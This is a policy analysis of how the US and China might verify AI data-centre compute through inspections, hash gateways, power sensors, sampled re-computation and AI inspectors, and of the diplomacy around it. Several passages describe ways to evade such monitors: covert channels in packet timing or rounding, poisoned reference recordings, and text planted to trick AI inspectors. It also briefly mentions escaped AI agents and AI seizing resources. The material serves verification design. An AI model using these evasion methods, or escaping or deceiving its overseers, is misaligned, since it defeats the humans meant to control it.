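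### Counting the chips

Chinese inspectors would start by comparing the chips on site with the American declaration. They could also visit during construction, as the IAEA does at nuclear plants, to make sure the building has no hidden rooms. Cameras and entry records would later show whether anyone had moved chips or brought in new equipment. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates on-site inspection as usable now, but labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. The strictest audits, which would add destructive tests of sample hardware and constant monitoring for deception, are not yet feasible.

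Repairs would complicate the count. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) uses Meta's records from training Llama 3 to estimate one unexpected hardware failure for every 50,000 hours of chip use. At that rate, a site with 100,000 chips would have about 48 failures a day. An inspector might have to watch the repairs to make sure technicians weren't installing altered chips.

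A correct count shows that the chips are in the building, but not what they are computing or whether the state has more elsewhere. To look for chips elsewhere, inspectors could track random samples of chips from the factory until their owners destroy them. Chips sold before tracking began would be harder to trace.

### Recording the work

Some chips can sign a digital certificate that identifies the program, model and data behind a result, a process called attestation. Recent Nvidia chips have a related feature, confidential computing, which lets several parties run an agreed program on private data and see only the result. Harack describes a demonstration in which the non-profit OpenMined, the UK's AISI and Anthropic checked each other's code and then ran it on data that none of them had to reveal.

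He thinks this is probably good enough for commercial models but not for state secrets, because its designers weren't trying to stop a great power. Baker and colleagues report that Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 across its own and AMD's versions of such technology. Engineers usually can't repair a flaw in the hardware itself after manufacture. Replacing 4 million Nvidia H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

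Separate monitoring devices avoid some of these problems, because engineers can add them to existing data centres. Cankaya and colleagues have designed a gateway for all the traffic between a data centre and the outside world. It computes a hash of each batch of data, a short fingerprint that changes if the data changes but doesn't reveal the data. The inspectors receive the hashes, while the owner keeps the data. If the inspectors later ask about a batch, the owner can't substitute a harmless one, because its hash wouldn't match.

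The owner also has to be sure that the gateway isn't sending secrets to China along with the hashes. A glass-fibre splitter therefore gives the owner a copy of everything the inspectors receive, and the owner recomputes the hashes to check them. Both sides can examine the splitter, which contains no electronics, so neither has to trust the other's chips.

The inspectors worry that the owner will hide messages in ordinary traffic, for example by varying the gaps between packets of data. To prevent this, the gateway releases packets on a fixed schedule and overwrites their spare fields with random numbers that both sides help to generate. But the owner could still hide information in the model's answers. Rounding errors make the answers slightly unpredictable, so inspectors have to tolerate small differences when checking them. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this tolerance allows about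 0.1 bits of hidden information per token. In the worst case, a busy site with 200,000 chips could send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Making the model's answers exactly reproducible would prevent most of this leakage.

Even a perfect gateway would only control what left the building. The lab could still use its chips for forbidden research inside, and a very short message might be enough to pass on the main finding.

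Power sensors could help detect such work. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a probe to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of activity. A detector trained only on permitted work caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among customer requests, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. Two earlier classifiers, which had been given examples of training, were 97% and 98% accurate, but one caught only 43% of cases when the operator used an unfamiliar disguise.

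The owner could defeat Kimpson's detector by corrupting the recordings that define permitted work. Adding 90 seconds of training to about 28 minutes of these reference recordings completely hid one kind of disguised training from the detector. Inspectors would therefore have to control the reference recordings as carefully as the later monitoring. The test also used only a small model on a single chip, and the operator didn't adapt its disguises to the detector.

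Inspectors could learn more by monitoring the data that chips exchange during a training run. But the strongest forms of this monitoring would require manufacturers to redesign some of the hardware next to the chips. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEGs) would instead attach a security processor to each AI chip inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. The processor could certify what the chip had done or, if the parties agreed, stop it from doing forbidden work. Owners might reasonably fear that a rival would use that power to switch off their data centres.

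### Re-running a sample

The hashes show whether the owner has later changed its account of what the data centre did, but they don't show whether the account is true. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a June 2026 working paper by Cankaya, proposes checking random samples in a sealed room inside the owner's building. The room would contain three small groups of computers, one trusted by the owner, one by the inspectors and one by a third party.

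The inspectors choose some hashes, and the owner sends the matching data into the room along with the model and its settings. Each group of computers checks that the data matches the hashes and repeats the calculation. If it gets the same answer, it checks whether the work was allowed. A verdict leaves the room only if all three groups agree.

Random sampling keeps the work manageable. If a fraction *p* of the records is false and inspectors check *n* of them, their chance of finding at least one false record is

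1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

With 3,000 checks, inspectors have a 95% chance of catching an owner who falsifies one record in 1,000, however large the data centre is. If every record covers the same amount of computing, the falsified records cover the work of 100 chips at the American site. If those chips were H100s, they would need about 80 years to complete a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

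A forbidden use of a finished model could be far smaller than a secret training run. If the owner falsified only one record in 100,000, 3,000 checks would miss the falsification 97% of the time. Sampling is therefore much better at catching a large secret training run than a few requests for help with a weapon.

Re-running a calculation exactly is hard because chips round numbers as they add them, and a different order of addition gives a slightly different result. Cankaya would require the owner to log the hardware, software and number of requests processed together, so that other machines could reproduce the rounding. He has demonstrated this on a model with 4 billion parameters, but his software isn't yet efficient.

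At a site where training was allowed, the owner would also commit to hashes of its code, data and regular saved copies of the model. Inspectors could start from one saved copy, repeat the next stretch of training and check whether the result matched the next copy. But a dishonest owner might be able to fabricate records that pass this test without having done the training. Baker and colleagues list detecting such forgeries as an open problem.

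Software bugs and faulty chips can also cause a mismatch, so a mismatch doesn't prove cheating. The agreement would soon collapse if inspectors treated every fault as a violation, but a cheat could always blame the equipment if they excused them all. Cankaya wants the two sides to agree beforehand on how to investigate mismatches.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting the checking computers in a data centre on neutral territory instead of in a room at every large data centre. There would be fewer rooms to guard, but owners of the inspected data centres would have to send encrypted secrets abroad.

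Zero-knowledge proofs might eventually make the room unnecessary. With these cryptographic proofs, the owner could show that a calculation was correct without revealing the private data behind it. In one test that Cankaya cites, a single Nvidia A100 took 803 seconds to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters, so 3,000 proofs would take it 28 days. Frontier models are much bigger, and nobody has yet worked out how to reproduce chips' rounding inside these proofs.

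### AI inspectors

Repeating a calculation shows that a particular model produced a particular answer. A person or program must still judge whether the answer served a customer's ordinary programming job or a forbidden AI research project. Fixed software tests would have to anticipate every case. Human inspectors are more flexible, but they remember what they have read, and their own government could recruit them as spies, as the CIA did with inspectors in Iraq.

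An AI inspector could read the files, decide what to examine next and report only whether it had found a violation. The lab could then insist on wiping the inspector's memory. Cankaya describes a protocol whose AI auditor can return only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". In a separate experiment, researchers had a version of Claude judge whether chips were training a model or running one, using measurements such as power and memory use.

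The lab's owner could plant text in its files that tricks an AI inspector into approving them, and whoever trained the inspector could have given it a hidden bias. The two governments might therefore each want to supply an inspector and compare the verdicts. The inspectors' government may also want to keep some test questions secret, since an owner who knew them could prepare a model to pass.

Yes-or-no answers protect large secrets better than small ones. If inspectors could ask 3,000 yes-or-no questions of their own choosing, they would receive at most 375 bytes of information. That is far too little to steal a model, but enough for a brief description of a training method. The owner would therefore want to approve the kinds of question in advance, and would also need to limit the number of apparent malfunctions, because a machine can be designed to leak information by failing.

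### Interviews and whistleblowers

Inspectors could also interview staff, and whistleblowers could report through protected channels. Both methods need little new technology and could reveal tampering with the equipment. Baker and colleagues count 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, and any of them might notice a violation. But a government could restrict a secret project to a few loyal people. An intelligence recursion would make that easier, because AI systems would do work that is now done by people who could report a violation.

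### Why inspectors need a secure lab

Either side could tamper with monitoring equipment to deceive or spy on the other. The lab's owner controls the building and may try to make a sensor report only innocent activity. The inspectors' government may try to hide a transmitter in the same sensor to spy on the lab.

Examining the equipment can miss tampering. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip by changing the chemical treatment of its silicon, without adding or moving any components, and even an electron microscope would be unlikely to reveal the change. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest that two rival blocs could each supply a security processor for every FlexHEG, and the device would lock if the two processors disagreed. They also suggest testing random samples from the factory. If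 someone had altered 1,000 devices, thoroughly testing one device in every 1,000 would have a 63% chance of catching at least one.

Inspectors need much of the security that protects a lab from spies, but they also have to stop the owner from secretly communicating with its own computers. An unrecorded wireless link or remote login would let the owner bypass the gateway. If security is poor, the hashes may cover only part of the traffic, so finding no violations would be weak evidence that the owner complied.

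A lab that followed the draft SL5 standard would have an isolated network, so inspectors would have few connections to monitor. The sealed room would need even stricter protection, because it would hold the owner's secrets beside computers that the inspectors trust. Cankaya warns that a leak of even a few bits could matter there. But the room might need only three server racks, so the owner could guard it more closely than the rest of the site.

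Other kinds of hardening would get in the inspectors' way. The table gives rough judgements.

| Measure | Effect on inspection | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A single connection to the outside | Helps | Inspectors can record everything that crosses it |
| Physical limit on outgoing data | Helps | It slows down thieves and an owner exporting forbidden results |
| Guards, cameras and entry records | Help if both sides can check them | They make tampering harder to hide |
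| Encryption of internal traffic | Depends on the owner | Inspectors need the keys, which the owner can release inside the sealed room |
| Burial of a declared site | Little effect | Inspectors can still enter and monitor its cables |
| Secret chip designs and closed supply chains | Hinder | Inspectors can't rule out hidden functions |
| Military equipment in the same building | Hinders | Visits may reveal unrelated secrets |
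| Undeclared sites and decoys | Block | Inspectors can't monitor a site they don't know about |

Harack and colleagues advise states to keep AI facilities away from sensitive military equipment for this reason. For armed forces that won't reveal where their chips are, they suggest putting a small data centre in a shipping container. Both sides would inspect and seal the container, and its owner could then move it to a secret location while its sensors kept reporting. They call the idea highly speculative. A rival might locate the container by setting off a small earthquake or an electromagnetic pulse and timing the sensors' response.

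### How ready is the technology?

In 2025, Harack and colleagues judged that states could not yet verify compliance with rules on the computations in data centres, but could after five years of serious effort. They thought engineers might design, build and install separate monitoring devices in as little as several months, while new security features in AI chips would take several years. In April 2026, Harack still expected a robust system to need a few more years of work.

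| Design | Progress by late 2026 | Time or cost |
|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | Usable now | Mainly the cost of labour |
| Attestation by existing chips | Commercial features available, with known weaknesses | Quick to adopt, but very expensive if states have to replace the chips |
| Gateway for outside traffic | A design and a slow software simulation | A small team could build a demonstration device in a few months |
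| Power sensors | Tests on individual chips | No estimate for a whole site |
| Re-running samples | Engineers are building a pilot on one rack | Depends on how many samples inspectors want |
| FlexHEGs | Design proposals and early research | Years for versions built into new chips |
| AI inspectors | Small demonstrations | No reliable estimate |

The gateway still needs a lot of engineering. The simulation by Cankaya and colleagues handled 39 megabits a second, while a typical connection at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits. Other engineers have built equipment that cleans traffic at the higher speed, but nobody has combined all the parts in a device that two hostile governments could trust.

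Cankaya wants the system to cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. If the 100,000 chips at the American site cost $30,000 each, the system would have to cost less than $300 million, and ideally less than $30 million. He also wants states to be able to install it within weeks or months. No one has yet shown that a working system could meet these targets.

The pilot on one rack is a project of Amodo, an engineering company that works on verification. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* also describes tests by the start-up Lucid Computing, in which a government-funded team tries to defeat monitoring equipment on racks of H100s. The team will publish both its failures and its successes. The results would be better evidence than the time estimates, most of which come from people who want the technology built.

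Funding has been small for a technology that may have to withstand the world's best intelligence agencies. Baker and colleagues found $4.1 million in grants for FlexHEG research in 2024 and expected another $2 million to $10 million for related hardware in 2025. Amodo reports that in July 2026 leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

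### What inspectors still couldn't check

Even a perfect inspection of the American site would not show whether there was a hidden facility of the size that Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could rule out. Tracking chips from the factory onward would help, but Aarne and Petrie accept that small amounts of unregistered computing power would probably remain outside any agreement.

Better algorithms would make those leftovers more dangerous. If algorithms kept improving at the pace they did between 2012 and 2023, in two years a cluster could do work that would take one eight times its size today. Researchers can develop some of the ideas behind these improvements on small machines or on paper, where inspectors wouldn't see them. Baker and colleagues think verification can't hold back a capability forever, but it could give states time to prepare defences before the capability spreads.

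Software that uses the internet is also hard to verify. Inspectors can repeat a calculation inside a data centre, but they can't make a changing website respond exactly as it did before. Harack and colleagues say their system alone can't verify work that uses such outside tools. AI agents doing research often need these tools, so a lab might have to cut the agents off from the internet or save everything they received.

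Inspectors also cannot know what a government will do with a model later. They can confirm that a data centre used an approved model to write software for customers last month, but the same model might be able to design weapons or improve AI systems, and the owner could expel the inspectors and use it that way.

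## Would losing espionage push the United States and China to negotiate?

If the United States and China could no longer spy on each other's AI labs, each might decide to admit foreign inspectors in exchange for being able to see inside the other's labs again. This is the hopeful case for closing off espionage. For this to happen, spying has to stop working, each government has to become less sure of what the other is doing, both have to want reassurance, and one has to offer inspections that the other accepts.

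### Where the hypothesis could fail

Losing espionage would push the United States and China to negotiate only if spying failed badly on both sides. That is probably years away, because no leading lab seems able to keep out a rival state that makes breaking in a top priority. Even then, satellites would still show the size of data centres, and an agent who joined a lab years earlier might stay in place after hackers had lost their access. An intelligence agency with one good source has little reason to tell its government that inspectors are needed. The agency also may not know that its spying has failed, because a source whom the lab has discovered and is feeding false documents can look like one who is still working.

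For the loss of espionage to push a government to negotiate, the loss must also worry that government. Iraq's secrecy after Osirak instead reassured outsiders, who thought there was little left to find. AI labs are too conspicuous to be dismissed that way, but Beijing would also have to take seriously the possibility of a sudden breakthrough inside one. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) describes two official safety frameworks that suggest it does. The first, overseen by China's internet regulator and dated September 2024, warned that future AI might obtain outside resources, copy itself and seek power. An expanded version a year later added that AI might first make a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence. However, both frameworks concern loss of control, and an official who fears that may worry about Chinese labs as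 much as American ones.

A government that is unsure about its rival may also prefer a bigger lead to mutual reassurance. In November 2026, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent argued that American labs had to stay ahead because their lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). On that view, knowing less about China is a reason to move faster. Washington would want mutual reassurance only if it thought its lead could frighten China into doing something dangerous.

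Governments that want reassurance may settle for talks, which are less demanding than inspections. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), former American officials argue that AI safety talks give Washington valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. Such talks would be more valuable if spying became harder. But if Beijing concluded that the Americans were using the talks to gather intelligence, it could send people who knew very little.

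American policy toward China already offers a partial test of whether losing espionage would lead to negotiation. Arnold thinks Chinese labs are harder to infiltrate than American ones, so if poor visibility led governments to seek inspections, the United States should have been asking for them. Instead, it has tightened its chip controls, and Stokes of CNAS has discussed strikes on Chinese data centres. The test is imperfect because American officials believe they are ahead, and a government can tolerate knowing less about a rival it considers slow. Bessent, for example, said China was probably "many years behind" in developing its own chips.

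### Four responses to a closed lab

A rival that can no longer observe a lab could negotiate, attack, race or accept not knowing what the lab is doing. The conditions in the table are judgements based on the historical cases and the models of attack and inspection.

| Response | Conditions that favour it | Nearest precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed inspection | Both sides lack a specific fact, neither expects to win soon, and inspectors can establish the fact without learning much else | The counting of mobile missiles |
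| Cruder sabotage or attack | The rival thinks a breakthrough is close, the site is exposed, and retaliation looks bearable | The bombing of Fordow |
| Worst-case racing | Neither side can stop the other's project, and both think the gap is small | American overestimates of Soviet bombers and missiles |
| Acceptance of ignorance | Coming second looks survivable, or leaders have more urgent problems | China's nuclear programme in 1964 |

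Agreed inspection depends on the most conditions, because the two sides would need a question that inspectors can answer, and both countries' leaders would have to want a deal.

Cruder methods work without a source inside the lab. Besides using missiles or attacking power lines, a state can restrict the supply of chips, which slows harmless and dangerous projects alike. The US Commerce Department did this again on 16 November 2026, when it further limited China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. These controls serve other US aims too, but they suit a government that can't tell which Chinese projects to worry about.

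Racing is the easiest response to start, because it requires no treaty or attack and AI companies want to build better models anyway. It seems the most likely of the four responses as long as both governments believe the gap is small. Accepting ignorance is easier for a government that could cope with being second, which is what Mazarr's resilience strategy aims for, but a single alarming report could change that government's mind.

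One response can also lead to another. Iran's secret plant led to negotiated access and later to bombing. A race might end in inspections after an accident frightened both sides. If an inspection agreement collapsed, each side would have detailed knowledge of the other's sites and a new grievance.

### Sabotage as leverage

Hendrycks and Khoja rely on the threat of sabotage to make states accept verification. A government has a reason to prove that its AI projects are harmless if a rival can sabotage them, but it can refuse to discuss them if no rival can. On this argument, securing the projects against spying and sabotage takes away the rival's information and the government's motive for offering inspections instead.

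In their proposal, sabotage would also help enforce agreements. They doubt that wary rivals would accept a halt to AI development unless each side could both detect and stop violations. If inspectors found that a Chinese lab had begun a forbidden intelligence recursion, the United States could enforce the agreement itself by disabling the project with a cyberattack. But if the lab were fully protected against cyberattacks, the United States would have to choose between missile strikes, economic penalties and restarting its own research.

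The argument about leverage can be put as a simple comparison. Suppose an owner expects a rival's sabotage to succeed with probability *q* and to cause a loss *D*. Admitting inspectors would end the sabotage but reveal secrets worth *k*. The owner admits them if

*q* × *D* > *k*

Suppose *D* is 30 and *k* is 10. If *q* is 0.8, the expected loss from sabotage is 24, which is more than *k*, so the owner lets the inspectors in. If hardening cuts *q* to 0.2, the expected loss is only 6, and the owner keeps them out. But hardening may also reduce *k*, because a physical limit on outgoing data stops inspectors as well as hackers from taking the model. If *k* falls to 4, the owner admits the inspectors again, although it gains only 2 from the deal instead of 14.

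This assumes that the sabotage stops once the inspectors arrive. If the owner of the unhardened lab expected the rival to continue the sabotage and succeed half the time, inspections would reduce the owner's expected loss by only 9, and it would refuse them. Iraq's behaviour in the 1990s fits this, since it gave in to severe threats only when it also had credible assurances. Hendrycks and Khoja explain how a state could increase its pressure on a rival, but not how it could convince an inspected rival that the pressure was over.

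### What a secure state can choose to show

The reply to the leverage argument is that a state has to control its secrets before it can trade them. China has little reason to bargain for a look inside an American lab if it is already reading the staff's messages. A secure lab could offer to prove that its chips were only running models for customers, without revealing its training methods. The US government would also have a better idea of what China had seen, so it could correct a misunderstanding before it led to an accusation.

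But nobody will believe a state that chooses everything it shows, so inspectors still have to pick the records they check. Security gives the owner more say over the kinds of questions inspectors may ask.

A state that can accept inspections may still not want them, and hardening weakens one reason to want them. But hardening does little to reduce the threat of missiles, so a project's owner who feared a preventive war would have good reason to reassure the rival even if its own computers were secure. The missile threat is clumsy leverage, though, because a state can't safely fire even a small missile at a nuclear power as a warning, as it can with a small cyberattack.

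The owner's other remaining motive for accepting inspections is to see the rival's labs, since inspections would presumably be mutual. If the owner values that at *b*, it accepts inspections when *q* × *D* + *b* is greater than *k*. With *q* at 0.2 and *k* still at 10, *b* has to be more than 4. Hardening the owner's labs lowers *q* and makes the owner less willing to negotiate, while hardening the rival's labs raises *b* and makes the owner more willing. Supporters of MAIM emphasise the loss of leverage, while the hypothesis that losing espionage would encourage negotiation depends on the growing value of seeing the rival's labs.

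### Who moves first when one side is more open?

If American labs became more secure and Chinese labs did not, the United States would have less reason to accept inspectors and China would have more reason to ask for them. China can probably learn more about American labs now than the United States can learn about Chinese ones. Suppose China can find out 70% of what it wants to know, and the United States 30%. If inspections brought both up to 90%, China would gain 20 percentage points and the United States 60, so China would be reluctant to give up as much for them as the United States would. Khrushchev was in a similar position when he rejected Open Skies. If American labs became secure enough to cut China's figure to 30% as well, both countries would gain 60 points from inspections and an even trade would be possible.

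A single percentage doesn't capture openness, because American and Chinese companies are open about different things. American companies publish a good deal about how far they have automated their research, but they usually keep the weights of their best models private. Chinese companies are more secretive about their labs but release many of their models. According to the Straits Times, they promote open-weight models partly by arguing that cybersecurity teams can inspect and modify them. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, used a model from the Chinese company Z.AI to investigate a break-in by escaped OpenAI agents in July 2026, after more tightly restricted American models proved less useful.

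China might ask to test unreleased American models, while the United States might ask to visit Chinese labs. It is hard to judge whether such a swap is fair, but the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on an uneven one when START opened a missile plant in each country to monitors.

The country whose AI projects are easier to observe would risk less by disclosing first, because it would mostly confirm what its rival already knows. For the same reason, its offer would reassure the rival less. An American president could start by showing Chinese experts how one data centre records its work for customers, but critics would point to American accusations that Chinese labs have distilled American models. A Chinese leader who went first would give Washington more new information, and might reveal how short of chips Chinese labs were.

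### What Trump and Xi agreed

In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Donald Trump met Xi in Busan in October 2025 and in Beijing in May 2026, where they agreed to start a new round of AI safety talks. By September, American and Chinese teams were discussing AI during trade consultations, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026).

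Trump and Xi met again in Washington on 24 September. The White House announced afterwards that the two countries had established a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence" and would set up a communication channel for incidents (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). The governments also promised to speed up work on military crisis communications, but CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* found no major breakthroughs. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, notes that the summit ended without a formal agreement on AI and that American officials had announced plans for the incident channel before the presidents met.

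Trump prefers to call AI in general "super intelligence" because he thinks the word "artificial" makes it sound fake. The White House reported that both leaders had agreed to use the term. But the announcement from China's State Council, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), called the same forum the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The difference could matter because an agreement to limit superintelligence would have to distinguish it from ordinary AI, and Trump's term makes that harder.

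After the presidents next met, in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI shouldn't launch major military actions autonomously. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government has explained how this will work. The official Chinese account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), says Xi urged the two countries to coordinate against AI's security risks and keep the technology under human control, but it doesn't mention a separate agreement on military decisions.

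At the Shenzhen gathering, Trump also opposed global rules that might constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). He could still accept a deal between two countries, and he called for more cooperation with China on "super intelligence" when he met Xi. They are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

This diplomacy shows that the two governments can start talking about AI without any public threat of sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja could fairly answer that talking is easy, and that neither country has yet agreed to anything that would slow its labs or open them to the other. Because spying hasn't failed, the diplomacy also doesn't show what would happen if it did.

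### Nuclear-style safeguards

Two weeks before the Washington summit, American expert Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and Chinese expert Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University published more detailed ideas in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*. Both belong to a dialogue on AI and national security that Brookings and Tsinghua University have convened since 2019. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reports that the dialogue helps inform official discussions, but that neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals.

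Sisson argues that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. An autonomous system might malfunction or exceed its instructions, and the victim would struggle to tell whether anyone had ordered the attack. Jiang wants red lines to stop AI from deciding by itself to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems, and he wants protection for energy, finance and healthcare. He also wants the countries to agree on what "meaningful human control" means, so that they can't use the phrase to justify very different weapons.

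These rules would have little effect on MAIM. If strategically important infrastructure included AI data centres, Sisson's rule would stop an AI system from attacking one on its own, but a president could still order the attack. A rule about who gives the order is also hard to verify from outside, because a cyberattack looks much the same to its victim whether a person or a machine started it.

Jiang also proposes a military hotline for AI incidents, which one government could use to tell the other that a strange AI operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. The hotline could also be useful after covert sabotage, although a saboteur would give the same explanations. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University doubts that Chinese officials would answer. They refused American calls when a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in February 2023, and she expects no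 one in the Chinese system to speak until the top leaders decide on a response, which may take days. But Jiang is worried about automated exchanges that escalate too quickly for people to intervene.

### The false report about a Chinese ship

In the same month, news broke of an AI-related scare between the two countries that had happened in the spring. Lillis and Cohen of CNN describe it, citing unnamed sources, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (2026). During the war with Iran, a false intelligence report circulated across the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. According to *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026), an analyst at US Special Operations Command had generated the report with a large language model, and the military quickly prepared to intercept the ship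 by force.

Biddle's headline overstates the evidence. Boarding the ship could have caused a serious clash, but nobody knows whether it would have led to war. The incident was also an intelligence error unrelated to any race between AI projects, and the weapons programme that worried the military was nuclear.

The ship example is still a warning about what might replace spies. Without a source inside a foreign lab, analysts would have to infer more from satellite images, purchases and scraps of text, and they would probably use AI to do it. A mistaken report that China had begun an intelligence recursion would be harder to disprove than a mistaken report about a ship's cargo. A hotline might not help either, because an officer who believes a ship is carrying nuclear components has a reason not to alert its owner before boarding it.

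### Chinese views of American calls to slow down

In September 2026, Anthropic's leaders called for slower AI development, and the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, dismissed the idea as a "Cold War" tactic. Chinese officials have been more measured, accepting that AI could escape human control but insisting that safety must not become a pretext for technological barriers. To Beijing, a call to slow down can look like an attempt to preserve the American lead, particularly while Washington restricts chip sales.

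Chinese officials also worry about existing American models. Chen Yixin, China's state security minister, wrote on 13 September that Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could pose serious risks to the country's critical information infrastructure. That gives Chinese intelligence a reason to keep watching American labs whether or not any of them is close to superintelligence.

China has an office that could negotiate over AI as an arms control problem. The foreign ministry's arms control department, which deals with nuclear weapons and missiles, is also responsible for AI. The United States divides this work among the White House, the State Department and the Pentagon.

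Neither government appears to have proposed inspecting the other's labs. The September announcements promised a dialogue and an incident channel, and the official Chinese account of the November meeting doesn't mention inspection. The nearest idea in public debate comes from Anthropic, which wants independent monitors inside AI companies. That would be a smaller step than admitting a rival government's inspectors. China hasn't proposed such monitors, although its standards let developers commission outside safety assessments and provide for independent testing of open models.
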